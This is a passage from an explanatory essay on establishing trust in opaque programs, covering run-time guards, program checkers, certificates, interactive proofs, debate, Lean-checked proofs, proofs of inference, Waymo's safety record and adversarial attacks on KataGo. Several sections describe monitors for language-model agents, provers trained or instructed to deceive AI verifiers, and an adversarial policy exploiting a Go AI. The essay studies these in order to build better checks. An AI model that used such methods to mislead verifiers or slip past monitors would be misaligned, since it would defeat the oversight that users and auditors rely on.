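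Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the aircraft saved. DefenceTalk reports that before the system existed, Air Force F-16s crashed into terrain 34 times between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such fatal accidents. That figure comes from one of the developers, and a count of saves doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent. But there is little doubt that a pilot unconscious in a steep dive would have crashed without it.

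The developers gave the collision-avoidance system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single needless activation would probably make pilots do so. It is better for the guard to miss slightly more collisions than for pilots to leave it off.

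In 1995, researchers studied when pilots would consider an automatic recovery needless. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. From the pilots' ratings of these runs, the researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For low flying, pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety margins, which gives less protection.

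The "do no harm" requirement matters because a guard that can overrule the pilot can also cause a crash. If the navigation system failed and gave the wrong orientation, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and does not activate if it detects a failure.

### A standard for untrusted aircraft software

Guards are of particular interest in civil aviation because test flights alone cannot show that a neural network fails rarely enough. Hobbs and colleagues explain that regulators call a failure "extremely improbable" only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours.

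The standards organization ASTM first published a standard for guards on unmanned aircraft in 2017. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, includes worked examples of a ground-collision system and a machine-learning autopilot. It calls the approach run-time assurance because the assurance comes from checks during operation rather than from how developers built the untrusted software. It lists among the benefits that manufacturers can update that software after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

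In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the standard requires in return a monitor that can detect the untrusted function's misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe, for every condition in which the untrusted function will operate. If either is missing for some combination of speed and altitude, for example, the manufacturer must develop one or forbid the aircraft to operate there. The guard must also meet the level of assurance that regulators would have required of the function it guards. The standard therefore keeps the requirements but applies them to a smaller program that people can verify, because nobody can verify the untrusted one.

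This works only if the guard's information is also reliable. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the guard should not use data from an unverified source without first checking its consistency. This is a serious restriction for a car. The braking calculation is simple, but the car may rely on a neural network to detect a pedestrian 50 m ahead. That network then belongs to the *trusted base*, the parts of an arrangement that must be right for its assurance to hold, so the guard is no longer as simple as its formula.

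### Robots with an ethical layer

Some roboticists want guards to enforce broader rules, such as protecting people from harm. An *ethical layer* is a separate part of a robot's software that simulates the consequences of possible actions, checks them against ethical rules and can override the robot's ordinary controller. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that a veto is not enough, because a robot may also do wrong by standing still while someone walks into danger. Their layer can therefore start actions itself.

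They wrote the layer's decision rules in explicit logic. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of a model, to prove that the rules obeyed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They chose these laws from science fiction because they are familiar, not because they are good ethics. The proof covers only what the layer decides given its beliefs about the world. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will step aside, the layer can follow its rules and still let the person get hurt.

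Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, found a different problem. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which played a human. The "human" had to choose between two buttons without knowing which carried a reward, but its robot assistant knew. About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button or pointing to either button. It simulated where both robots would end up and scored each outcome by how good it was for the human. When the human headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

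The researchers then changed one line of code so that the score depended on the assistant's own reward. The assistant went to the correct button itself and ignored the human. When they instead put a minus sign in front of the human's score, the assistant directed the human towards the wrong button.

Vanderelst and Winfield showed only three runs of each kind, with a "human" programmed to believe the assistant, so the experiment is a demonstration and not a measurement. But the argument doesn't depend on the number of runs, because a program that can predict which action will help a person can also predict which will harm them. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent this misuse and that legislation is needed.

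The danger is smaller for simpler guards. A saboteur could make a braking guard brake for no reason or never brake, which might well kill someone, but could not use it to deceive people. An ethical layer is easier to abuse because it models what people want and how they respond.

### Fixed rules for software agents

Engineers can also put simple guards on AI agents that work entirely in software. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which language models write and run programs to process tables of data. These programs can fail without causing an error, for example when a filter removes 95% of the rows. A monitor with fixed thresholds checks for sudden changes in the number of rows, too many missing values and excessive costs. It can let the work continue, issue a warning, pause, retry or abort.

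The monitor makes no calls to a language model, so it takes little compute to run, and an agent can't get an action approved by arguing for it. Fallbacks are also easier to find for software than for an aircraft in flight, because a data-processing job can usually just stop. Stopping isn't an adequate fallback for every agent, because it doesn't recall an email the agent has already sent.

Writing the rule is harder. Removing 95% of the rows is a mistake in most jobs, but it is correct if the user asked for one month of data out of twenty. A program may also average the wrong column without crossing any threshold. Khurana therefore doesn't claim to guarantee correct results. A chess guard that checks only whether moves are legal would likewise allow blunders.

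## The case for answers that come with proof

A guard can stop a program from doing certain kinds of harm, but it can't show that a particular answer is right. A more ambitious proposal is to accept only answers that a trusted checker can test, so it doesn't matter whether the program that produces them is opaque or even malicious.

The proposal is attractive only if checking an answer is easier than finding it, and it is often much easier. Gyurova (2015), in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, compared the two for several standard problems at practical sizes. Checking was about 10,000 times faster than solving for systems of linear equations, and about a million times faster for linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints such as budgets. For sorting, it was only about 35 times faster.

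### Program checkers

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a theory. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's original definition. A program checker belongs to one problem and works with any program meant to solve that problem. It receives the program, one input *I*, and a number *k* that sets how confident the user wants to be. It can't look inside the program, but it can run the program on *I* and on any other inputs it chooses, and it can make random choices. Its verdict is either "correct" or "buggy", with two guarantees:

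- If the program is right on every input, the verdict is "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.
- If the program's answer on *I* is wrong, the verdict is "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.

Neither guarantee covers a program that is right on *I* but wrong on some other input. Either verdict is acceptable in that case, because the answer is correct but the program is buggy.

A checker could meet these guarantees and still be useless if it solved the problem with a program known to be correct and compared the answers. A user who had such a program wouldn't need the one being checked. Kompella and Adleman therefore also require checking to take much less time than solving the problem, not counting the time the program takes to answer the checker's questions.

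Their own checker shows why it helps to run the program on other inputs. Cryptographic software often has to compute the remainder when a large power is divided by another number. Suppose a program gives 5 as the remainder of 3^4 divided by 7. (The right answer is 4, since 81 = 77 + 4.) The checker picks a random exponent, say 2, and runs the program on 3^2 and 3^6, getting 2 and 1. Since 3^4 × 3^2 = 3^6, the product of the remainders for 3^4 and 3^2 should leave 1 when divided by 7. But 5 × 2 = 10 leaves 3, so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

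A program could pass this test if its errors were consistent with each other. For example, if it computed powers of 2 whenever it should have computed powers of 3, its answers would still multiply correctly. The checker therefore first tests whether the program is right for most exponents. It starts with very short ones, which it can check directly, and uses those results to test longer ones. The number of multiplications this takes grows only with the logarithm of the exponent's length, while the best known way to compute the power takes a number proportional to the length. The user still has to run the program many extra times.

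### Freivalds' test

Some checkers don't need to query the program. The best-known one tests the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, credits it to a 1979 paper by Rusins Freivalds.

Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers gives another list: each row of the matrix is matched with the list, entry by entry, and the products are added up. The product *AB* of two matrices has the property that multiplying it by any list *x* gives the same result as multiplying *x* first by *B* and then by *A*. So if a program returns a matrix *C* as the product, the checker can do the following:

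1. Make a list *x* by tossing a coin for each entry, which becomes 0 or 1.
2. Compute *Bx*, and multiply the result by *A*.
3. Compute *Cx*.
4. Reject *C* if the two results differ anywhere. Otherwise, repeat with a new *x* or accept.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program's answer, *C*, has 51 instead of 50. If *x* is (0, 1), then *A*(*Bx*) is (22, 50) and *Cx* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If *x* is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the error goes unnoticed.

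A correct matrix always passes. Etessami (2023) proves in *Randomized Algorithms* that a wrong matrix of any size fails each round with probability at least one half. Suppose *C* is wrong in row *i* and column *j*, and the coin for entry *j* of the list is tossed last. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes position *i* of the two results by different amounts, so at least one outcome of the last toss must make the results differ and expose the error.

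Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns in the usual way takes 1,000^3, or one billion, multiplications. One round of the test takes three matrix-by-list products, each with at most a million multiplications, so twenty rounds take at most 60 million, about one-seventeenth as many as computing the product. A wrong matrix passes all 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2^20, or about one in a million. By the same argument, a single round would work about as well if each entry of *x* were chosen at random from a million possible values instead of two. Raskhodnikova notes that without random choices, the fastest known way to check a product is to compute it.

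The one-in-a-million figure comes entirely from the checker's own coin tosses, so it holds however often the program makes mistakes, and even if somebody designed the wrong matrix to deceive. But the program must commit to *C* before it has access to *x*. If it had advance information that *x* would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column without being detected.

### Certificates

A certifying algorithm produces extra output that makes its answer easier to check, as the sorting program did when it noted where each item came from. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) introduces the idea with the problem of splitting a network into two parts so that every link connects one part to the other.

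Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two groups so that no two pupils who quarrel are together. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and a bare "no" gives the teacher nothing to check. A certifying program also lists the two groups when it answers yes. When it answers no, it lists a closed chain of quarrels among an odd number of pupils, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with David, David with Eva, and Eva with Ann. If Ann is in the first group, Ben must be in the second, Carla in the first, David in the second and Eva in the first. But Eva and Ann quarrel, so no division works.

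The program finds the chain by placing one pupil in the first group, everyone who quarrels with that pupil in the second, and so on, recording which pupil's quarrel decided each placement. If two quarreling pupils end up in the same group, it traces both back to the first pupil. The two paths and the quarrel that joins them form the chain. The teacher only needs to see why this chain rules out a division, not how the program found it, or even that every class without a solution contains an odd chain.

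McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms and argue that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. The computer scientists Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher had adopted the approach for their software library after finding a bug in its program for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. McConnell and colleagues concede that finding a suitable certificate for a new problem is still an art.

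Programmers can also get the checker wrong. Gyurova found that some examples in verification tools tested only which numbers occurred in a sorted list, not how many times each one occurred. Such a checker would accept 1, 1, 2 as the sorted version of 1, 2, 2. This is one reason to keep a checker small enough to prove correct.

For many yes-or-no questions, one answer is much harder to certify than the other. A programmer might ask whether a variable can ever equal 42 at a given point in a program. If the answer is yes, the certificate is an input that makes it happen, which the programmer can check by running the program on it. If the answer is no, the certificate has to be a proof that covers every input, because no single run can show that the variable never equals 42 there. Such proofs exist, but they can be extremely long.

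*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes a system for questions like these. Language models wrote all of the system's code and most of the paper, and no human reviewed either for correctness. This hardly matters when the answer is "yes", because the system replays the input, and only the replaying program has to be correct. When the answer is "no", the system compares answers from independently built translations of the problem and uses a formally verified checker to test certificates. Safety claims are usually of this harder kind, because they are claims that something will never happen.

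### Interactive proofs

A conversation can sometimes replace a long written proof. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced interactive proofs, in which an untrusted *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a trusted *verifier* with limited computing power that a claim is true. In *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, Mori and Itoh describe program checking as an application of this idea.

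Suppose a color-blind person holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they have different colors. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she did. The friend can always tell if the colors differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and would guess right in all 20 rounds of such a test about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers she is convinced, although she still can't see any difference. The test works only because she chooses at random and hides her choice.

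An interactive proof needs two properties, which Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state with separate error rates:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

The two error rates must add up to less than 1. In the example with the balls, ε_c is zero and ε_s is about one in a million. Soundness must hold even if the prover adapts its answers to earlier questions, which the programs in Blum's definition cannot do.

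Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes enormously long. This covers far more problems than are known to have short certificates, including, in principle, questions about chess positions in games of limited length. But the theorem doesn't limit the prover's work, so a protocol may protect the verifier and still be useless because no real machine could do the work required of an honest prover.

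### Training provers and verifiers

The protocols so far need a precise claim and a human designer who has worked out which questions to ask. Researchers have tried to get neural networks to learn these protocols instead. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained both the prover and the verifier. They rewarded the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that was right. These rewards favor a prover that helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and misleads it when the true answer is no, so the verifier also gets practice in resisting deception.

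In one task the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had none, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing spot it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it, but the protocol remained reliable. Verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

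Their theoretical guarantee depends on who chooses a strategy first. If the verifier chooses before it sees the question and the prover then responds, the stable outcomes of the game in their model are exactly the protocols that are sound and complete. If the prover goes first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because anything informative would also help the verifier recognize a "no". Hammond and Adam-Day found that the guarantee also relies on restricting the strategies the two networks can use. Without those restrictions, a stable outcome need not be a valid proof.

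Hammond and Adam-Day's own neural interactive proofs allow many rounds of questions and, in some versions, a second prover. In theory, this lets the verifier check much harder problems than it could with a single message. They again train both sides, and they ran experiments on a small graph problem and on checking whether code written by a language model meets its specification. Because the verifier learns from labeled examples, it may have a low average error and still accept a false claim that the prover has chosen carefully. Hammond and Adam-Day would prefer to minimize the worst error over all inputs, but during training they can measure only the worst error among the examples. The soundness of a learned verifier therefore has to be tested, unlike that of Freivalds' test, which has been proved.

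Self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid this problem by training only the prover and keeping a fixed verifier designed by hand. For instance, a model that gives 3 as the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 could add that 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 3 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 21 and 15 must also divide 3, so none can be larger than 3. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), soundness in this approach must hold against every prover, while researchers measure how often the model convinces the verifier across typical inputs. A badly trained model therefore fails to get true answers accepted, but it can't get false ones accepted more often than the verifier's error rate allows. Unlike proofs about a model's average accuracy, this protects the user on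 each answer. However, it only works for problems where someone can write the verifier.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two provers argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. In theory, this lets a limited judge decide very hard problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, a judge can check any computation of reasonable length with a number of human judgments that doesn't grow with the length. Their proof treats those judgments as correct by definition. Experimental results are less impressive. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but only slightly better than judges without help. Kenton and colleagues didn't train their debaters. Arnesen and colleagues did, and this made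 judges more accurate in debates but not with single advisers.

### When the verifier is a person

In the classical theory, the verifier carries out every check without error. Zhang and colleagues work out what happens when the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their main example, a language model outputs a conference schedule with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. She then picks requirements at random and checks the relevant entries against her own records. If any check fails, she rejects the schedule.

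Suppose the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements. A random check hits that requirement with probability 1/100, and if the organizer carries out 90% of her checks correctly, each check catches the conflict with probability 0.9%. A bad schedule therefore passes each check with probability 0.991. To bring its chance of acceptance down to 5%, she needs 332 checks, the smallest *n* for which 0.991^*n* is at most 0.05. She would still need 299 if she carried out every check correctly.

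An organizer with that much time would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes only 200 checks and, at the same error rate, would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks work poorly here because a bad schedule can be right almost everywhere. But in Freivalds' test, a single wrong entry in a million makes at least half of all possible checks fail. Much of the skill in designing an interactive proof is in making a small error show up in many places.

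Zhang and colleagues also compare five rounds of Freivalds' test with one direct multiplication, where a person puts the same total effort into each. They want at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Under their assumptions, a person multiplying directly may slip and accept a wrong product with probability up to 6.2%. The five rounds reduce this limit to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a right product from 93.8% to 91.1%, since every extra check is another opportunity for a mistake. These figures depend on guesses about how tiring each task is. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it meets both targets too.

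Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with no human participants, in which a second language model played the verifier. The prover answered a multiple-choice question, and the verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge part of the argument. The questions were the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 from the still harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the share of the prover's first answers that the verifier accepted unchanged.

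| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

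On the science questions, the verifier's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the first two pairs. The Gemini prover made too few mistakes to tell. On the harder exam, the Claude verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the claims that mattered.

They also told a prover to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. The verifier accepted 12 of 198 such answers, and 18 of 198 when the prover also knew that it faced a smaller model. These rates are fairly low, but they cover only two kinds of deception. The verifier could ask anything, and nobody knows how likely such questions are to expose a false claim. The simulations therefore test whether a skeptical conversation helps, but such a conversation is not a proof.

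### Mathematical proofs checked in Lean

Answers with proofs work best in mathematics. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a fairly small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or an AI wrote it.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that a smoothly flowing fluid can reach infinite speed if a smooth outside force acts on it, and a computer checked the proof. People can accept the result without retracing the agents' work or knowing why they tried one approach and not another.

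People still have to trust the checker and the statement. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what its readers think. If someone defined "solution" so strictly that none could exist, Lean would accept a proof that every solution has any given property. People also need to know that the proof doesn't add assumptions of its own, which software can check automatically.

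The outside force shows how much the exact statement matters. In November 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can occur without any such force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). This is a different theorem, and people have to read both statements to tell which one answers a given question. Still, a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so experts can examine them closely.

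Such a statement is much harder to write for a decision. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a formal claim doesn't show that it captures the original one, and that some questions, such as contested judgments, have no agreed truth for a proof to establish. "This applicant will repay" can turn out true or false, but it can't be deduced from the application form.

### Proofs that a model was run

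Someone who uses an AI model over the internet can't see which model produced the answer. The company might have switched to a cheaper one, or it might show auditors an unbiased model and use a biased one for everybody else. A *proof of inference* is a cryptographic proof that a stated model, with its stated weights (the numbers it learned in training), produced a particular output from a particular input. Cryptographers can produce one for any model, even when nobody can say what a correct output would be.

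The strongest proofs of this kind cover every step of the calculation and are short enough for a customer to check quickly, but they are hard to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra work at typically 1,000 times the original calculation or more. One such system takes about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights.

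Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation because it checks only a sample. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all the intermediate values in the calculation, so that it can't alter them later. The customer's software picks one output value at random and recalculates it from the values that feed into it, using the weights of the promised model. It then does the same for one of those earlier values, also picked at random, and continues back to the input. If the company ran a substantially different model, some step along the path should fail to match. The software checks a whole path because differences between models showed up mainly in the later layers, so a check on one random value would often miss them.

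This cuts the time for producing a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but the assurance is weaker. The method is meant to detect a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, not every small change. In experiments on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights, it detected such substitutions every time. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several ways of forging the intermediate values. All of them failed, though a cleverer forgery might succeed. Even a moderate chance of detection on each query may deter a company that answers thousands of them and faces a penalty if caught.

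Neither the full proof nor the sampled one shows that the output was right. If a bank's approved lending model relies on zip codes, the bank can still attach a valid proof to every unfair refusal. The owner of a chess program could likewise prove that its blunder came from the promised network.

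## The case for trusting a measured record

A certificate can only certify a precise claim, and most decisions don't come with one. The last of the four proposals is to judge an opaque program by how its past decisions turned out, as people judge a surgeon or a taxi driver. Patients can't inspect a surgeon's reasoning either. Bau says many doctors he knows regard a clinical trial as the ultimate proof that a treatment works, whether or not anyone can explain how. He adds that developers test speech and image recognizers more heavily than any employer tests a person hired for the same job.

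### Comparing frequencies

Genco and Primiero make the idea exact with a version of the λ-calculus, a minimal notation for writing programs. One operation runs a program *n* times and collects the outputs. The user then supplies a target, which is the share of runs in which each output ought to appear, and a threshold ε. A second operation, `Trust?`, returns "true" if every output's observed share differs from its target share by at most ε, and "false" otherwise.

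Suppose the program is a fair coin, the target is half heads and half tails, and ε is 1/4. In four tosses there are 16 equally likely sequences, and only four heads or four tails fail the test. A fair coin therefore passes with probability 14/16, or 87.5%. With eight tosses this rises to 93%, and with twelve to 96%. Genco and Primiero prove that it approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. (The rise isn't steady. With five tosses it is only 62.5%, because one head in five is already too far from half.)

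These figures show how often a fair coin passes, but a user also needs to know how often a biased one does. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time passes about 34% of the time with four tosses and 11% with twelve, so extra tosses help here too. They don't help against a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, because 70% is within the threshold. A stricter threshold would catch that coin but needs more tosses, roughly four times as many each time the threshold is halved. At ε = 0.05, the value in Genco and Primiero's general definition of confidence, a fair coin needs about 400 tosses to pass 95% of the time.

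The test suits opaque programs because it uses only their outputs. For the same reason, it can't show whether a particular output was right. A lending program that ought to refuse 30% of applicants could refuse the wrong 30% and still pass. To test decisions, someone has to label each one good or bad and then compare the share of bad ones with an acceptable share. Crashes can serve as labels for driving, and game results can serve as labels for chess, though computers can label every move only in endgames they have solved completely.

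### How many clean trials a claim needs

When failures are dangerous, the acceptable share is close to zero, and a good record may contain no failures at all. Suppose a program fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This means that a program with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

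After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1%. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the tester needs three million clean trials. One failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would take about 4.7 million trials. Supporting the aviation standard of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion clean hours.

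The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on four assumptions. The trials must come from the conditions in which people will use the program, in the same proportions, so a million drives on dry roads are weak evidence of how it will drive in snow. The program must stay the same throughout. One failure must not make another more likely, and someone must notice every failure.

### Confirming somebody else's figures

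The company that sells a model usually also keeps the record of its performance. An outside auditor could repeat the tests, but this is expensive if experts have to grade every answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the auditor can leave most of the grading to the company without having to trust it.

Suppose the company claims that its model answers 90% of customers' questions correctly. Let *g* be the difference between an error in this figure that the auditor would tolerate and one that she wants to catch. Working alone, she would have to grade about 1/*g*² answers, which is 10,000 if *g* is one percentage point (the exact number depends on how sure she wants to be). With the company's help, she can do the following:

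1. Collect about 1/*g*² fresh questions and send them to the company, which runs the model and reports a grade for every answer.
2. Check that the average of these grades is close to the claimed figure.
3. Pick about 1/*g* of the questions at random, grade those answers herself, and reject the claim if any of her grades differs from the company's.

If the true figure is one percentage point below the claim, the company has to falsify about 1% of the grades to make the average match. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 random checks then have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false grade, so the auditor only needs to grade a few hundred answers instead of 10,000 or more.

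She still has to collect all the questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that no conversation with the company can much reduce the number of questions needed, unless the true figure is close to 0 or 100%. The number falls to about 1/*g* if both sides generate artificial questions from shared random numbers, but a record on artificial questions may not carry over to real ones. If the two sides would, in good faith, grade 1% of answers differently, the method works only when *g* is more than two percentage points. The company must also not have seen the questions in advance or changed the model since.

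The method in *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) needs only one check, because it assumes two rival provers, at least one of whom is honest. In the paper's example, a researcher is choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, and testing one prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. She draws a sample of proteins and asks both provers for the models' predictions and the true answers. Anything the provers agree on must be right, since at least one of them is honest. If they disagree, she checks one disputed value, by experiment if necessary, and from then on believes the prover who got it right.

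A random sample isn't enough when both models are very good. Suppose one is wrong about one protein in a million and the other about two in a million. A sample of several thousand will probably contain no errors by either. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the provers help the researcher sample only from proteins on which the models disagree, and let her confirm that the sample is fair. If the two models' errors don't overlap, the worse model is wrong on two-thirds of these proteins, and checking a few dozen should show which model is better. To be as accurate with a single prover, she would need the true answer for almost every possible protein.

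The work the method requires from the provers can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this. The researcher also learns only which model is better, and both could be bad.

### Waymo's driving record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo compiled these figures itself, but from crashes that it must report to the federal government. The 82% figure is also close to the 81% that ConsumerAffairs reports from the insurers' study of an earlier period. The human figure includes an upward correction for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Jacobs adds that the average human driver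 is a low standard, since it includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

The 3/*n* rule shows how much the record supports in each city. Waymo had no crashes causing serious injury or death in three of its five cities:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit on Waymo's rate (3/*n*), per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
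| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the limit is less than a third of the human rate. In Austin it is only slightly lower, and in Atlanta it is higher. Over the same distance in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average, and would have had none about 15% of the time by luck. The zero counts could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

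The record was much less informative about freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, and in April and May 2026 several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix their software, and began gradually restoring the rides in late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*; CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

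All of this is consistent with the 82%. The human figures exclude freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover them. According to Waymo, the November construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in a crash record, and those drives count as clean trials. The failures also weren't independent. Three cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas three human drivers might not.

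Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes so often that miles driven on older versions may not reflect how today's cars drive. If every update reset the count, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash after each one to show that its cars still beat human drivers on that measure. The company could reasonably say that most updates are small and that the old miles still count for something, but someone has to know how the program works to tell whether an update's effects are small, and relying on a record was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

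### The attacks on KataGo

Few people try to make a robotaxi crash, but an opponent in a game is always looking for mistakes, so a long run of wins ought to be better evidence than a robotaxi's safety record. Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups they completely surround. KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, is far stronger than any human. Professionals and amateurs had used it for years before Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat it, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

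KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It started with random moves and faced weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began to win. To look ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it query this network but not read the numbers inside it.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games by tricking KataGo into passing too early, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

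KataGo's strength depends on how many positions, called visits, it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

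The attacking program is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only because it has found positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

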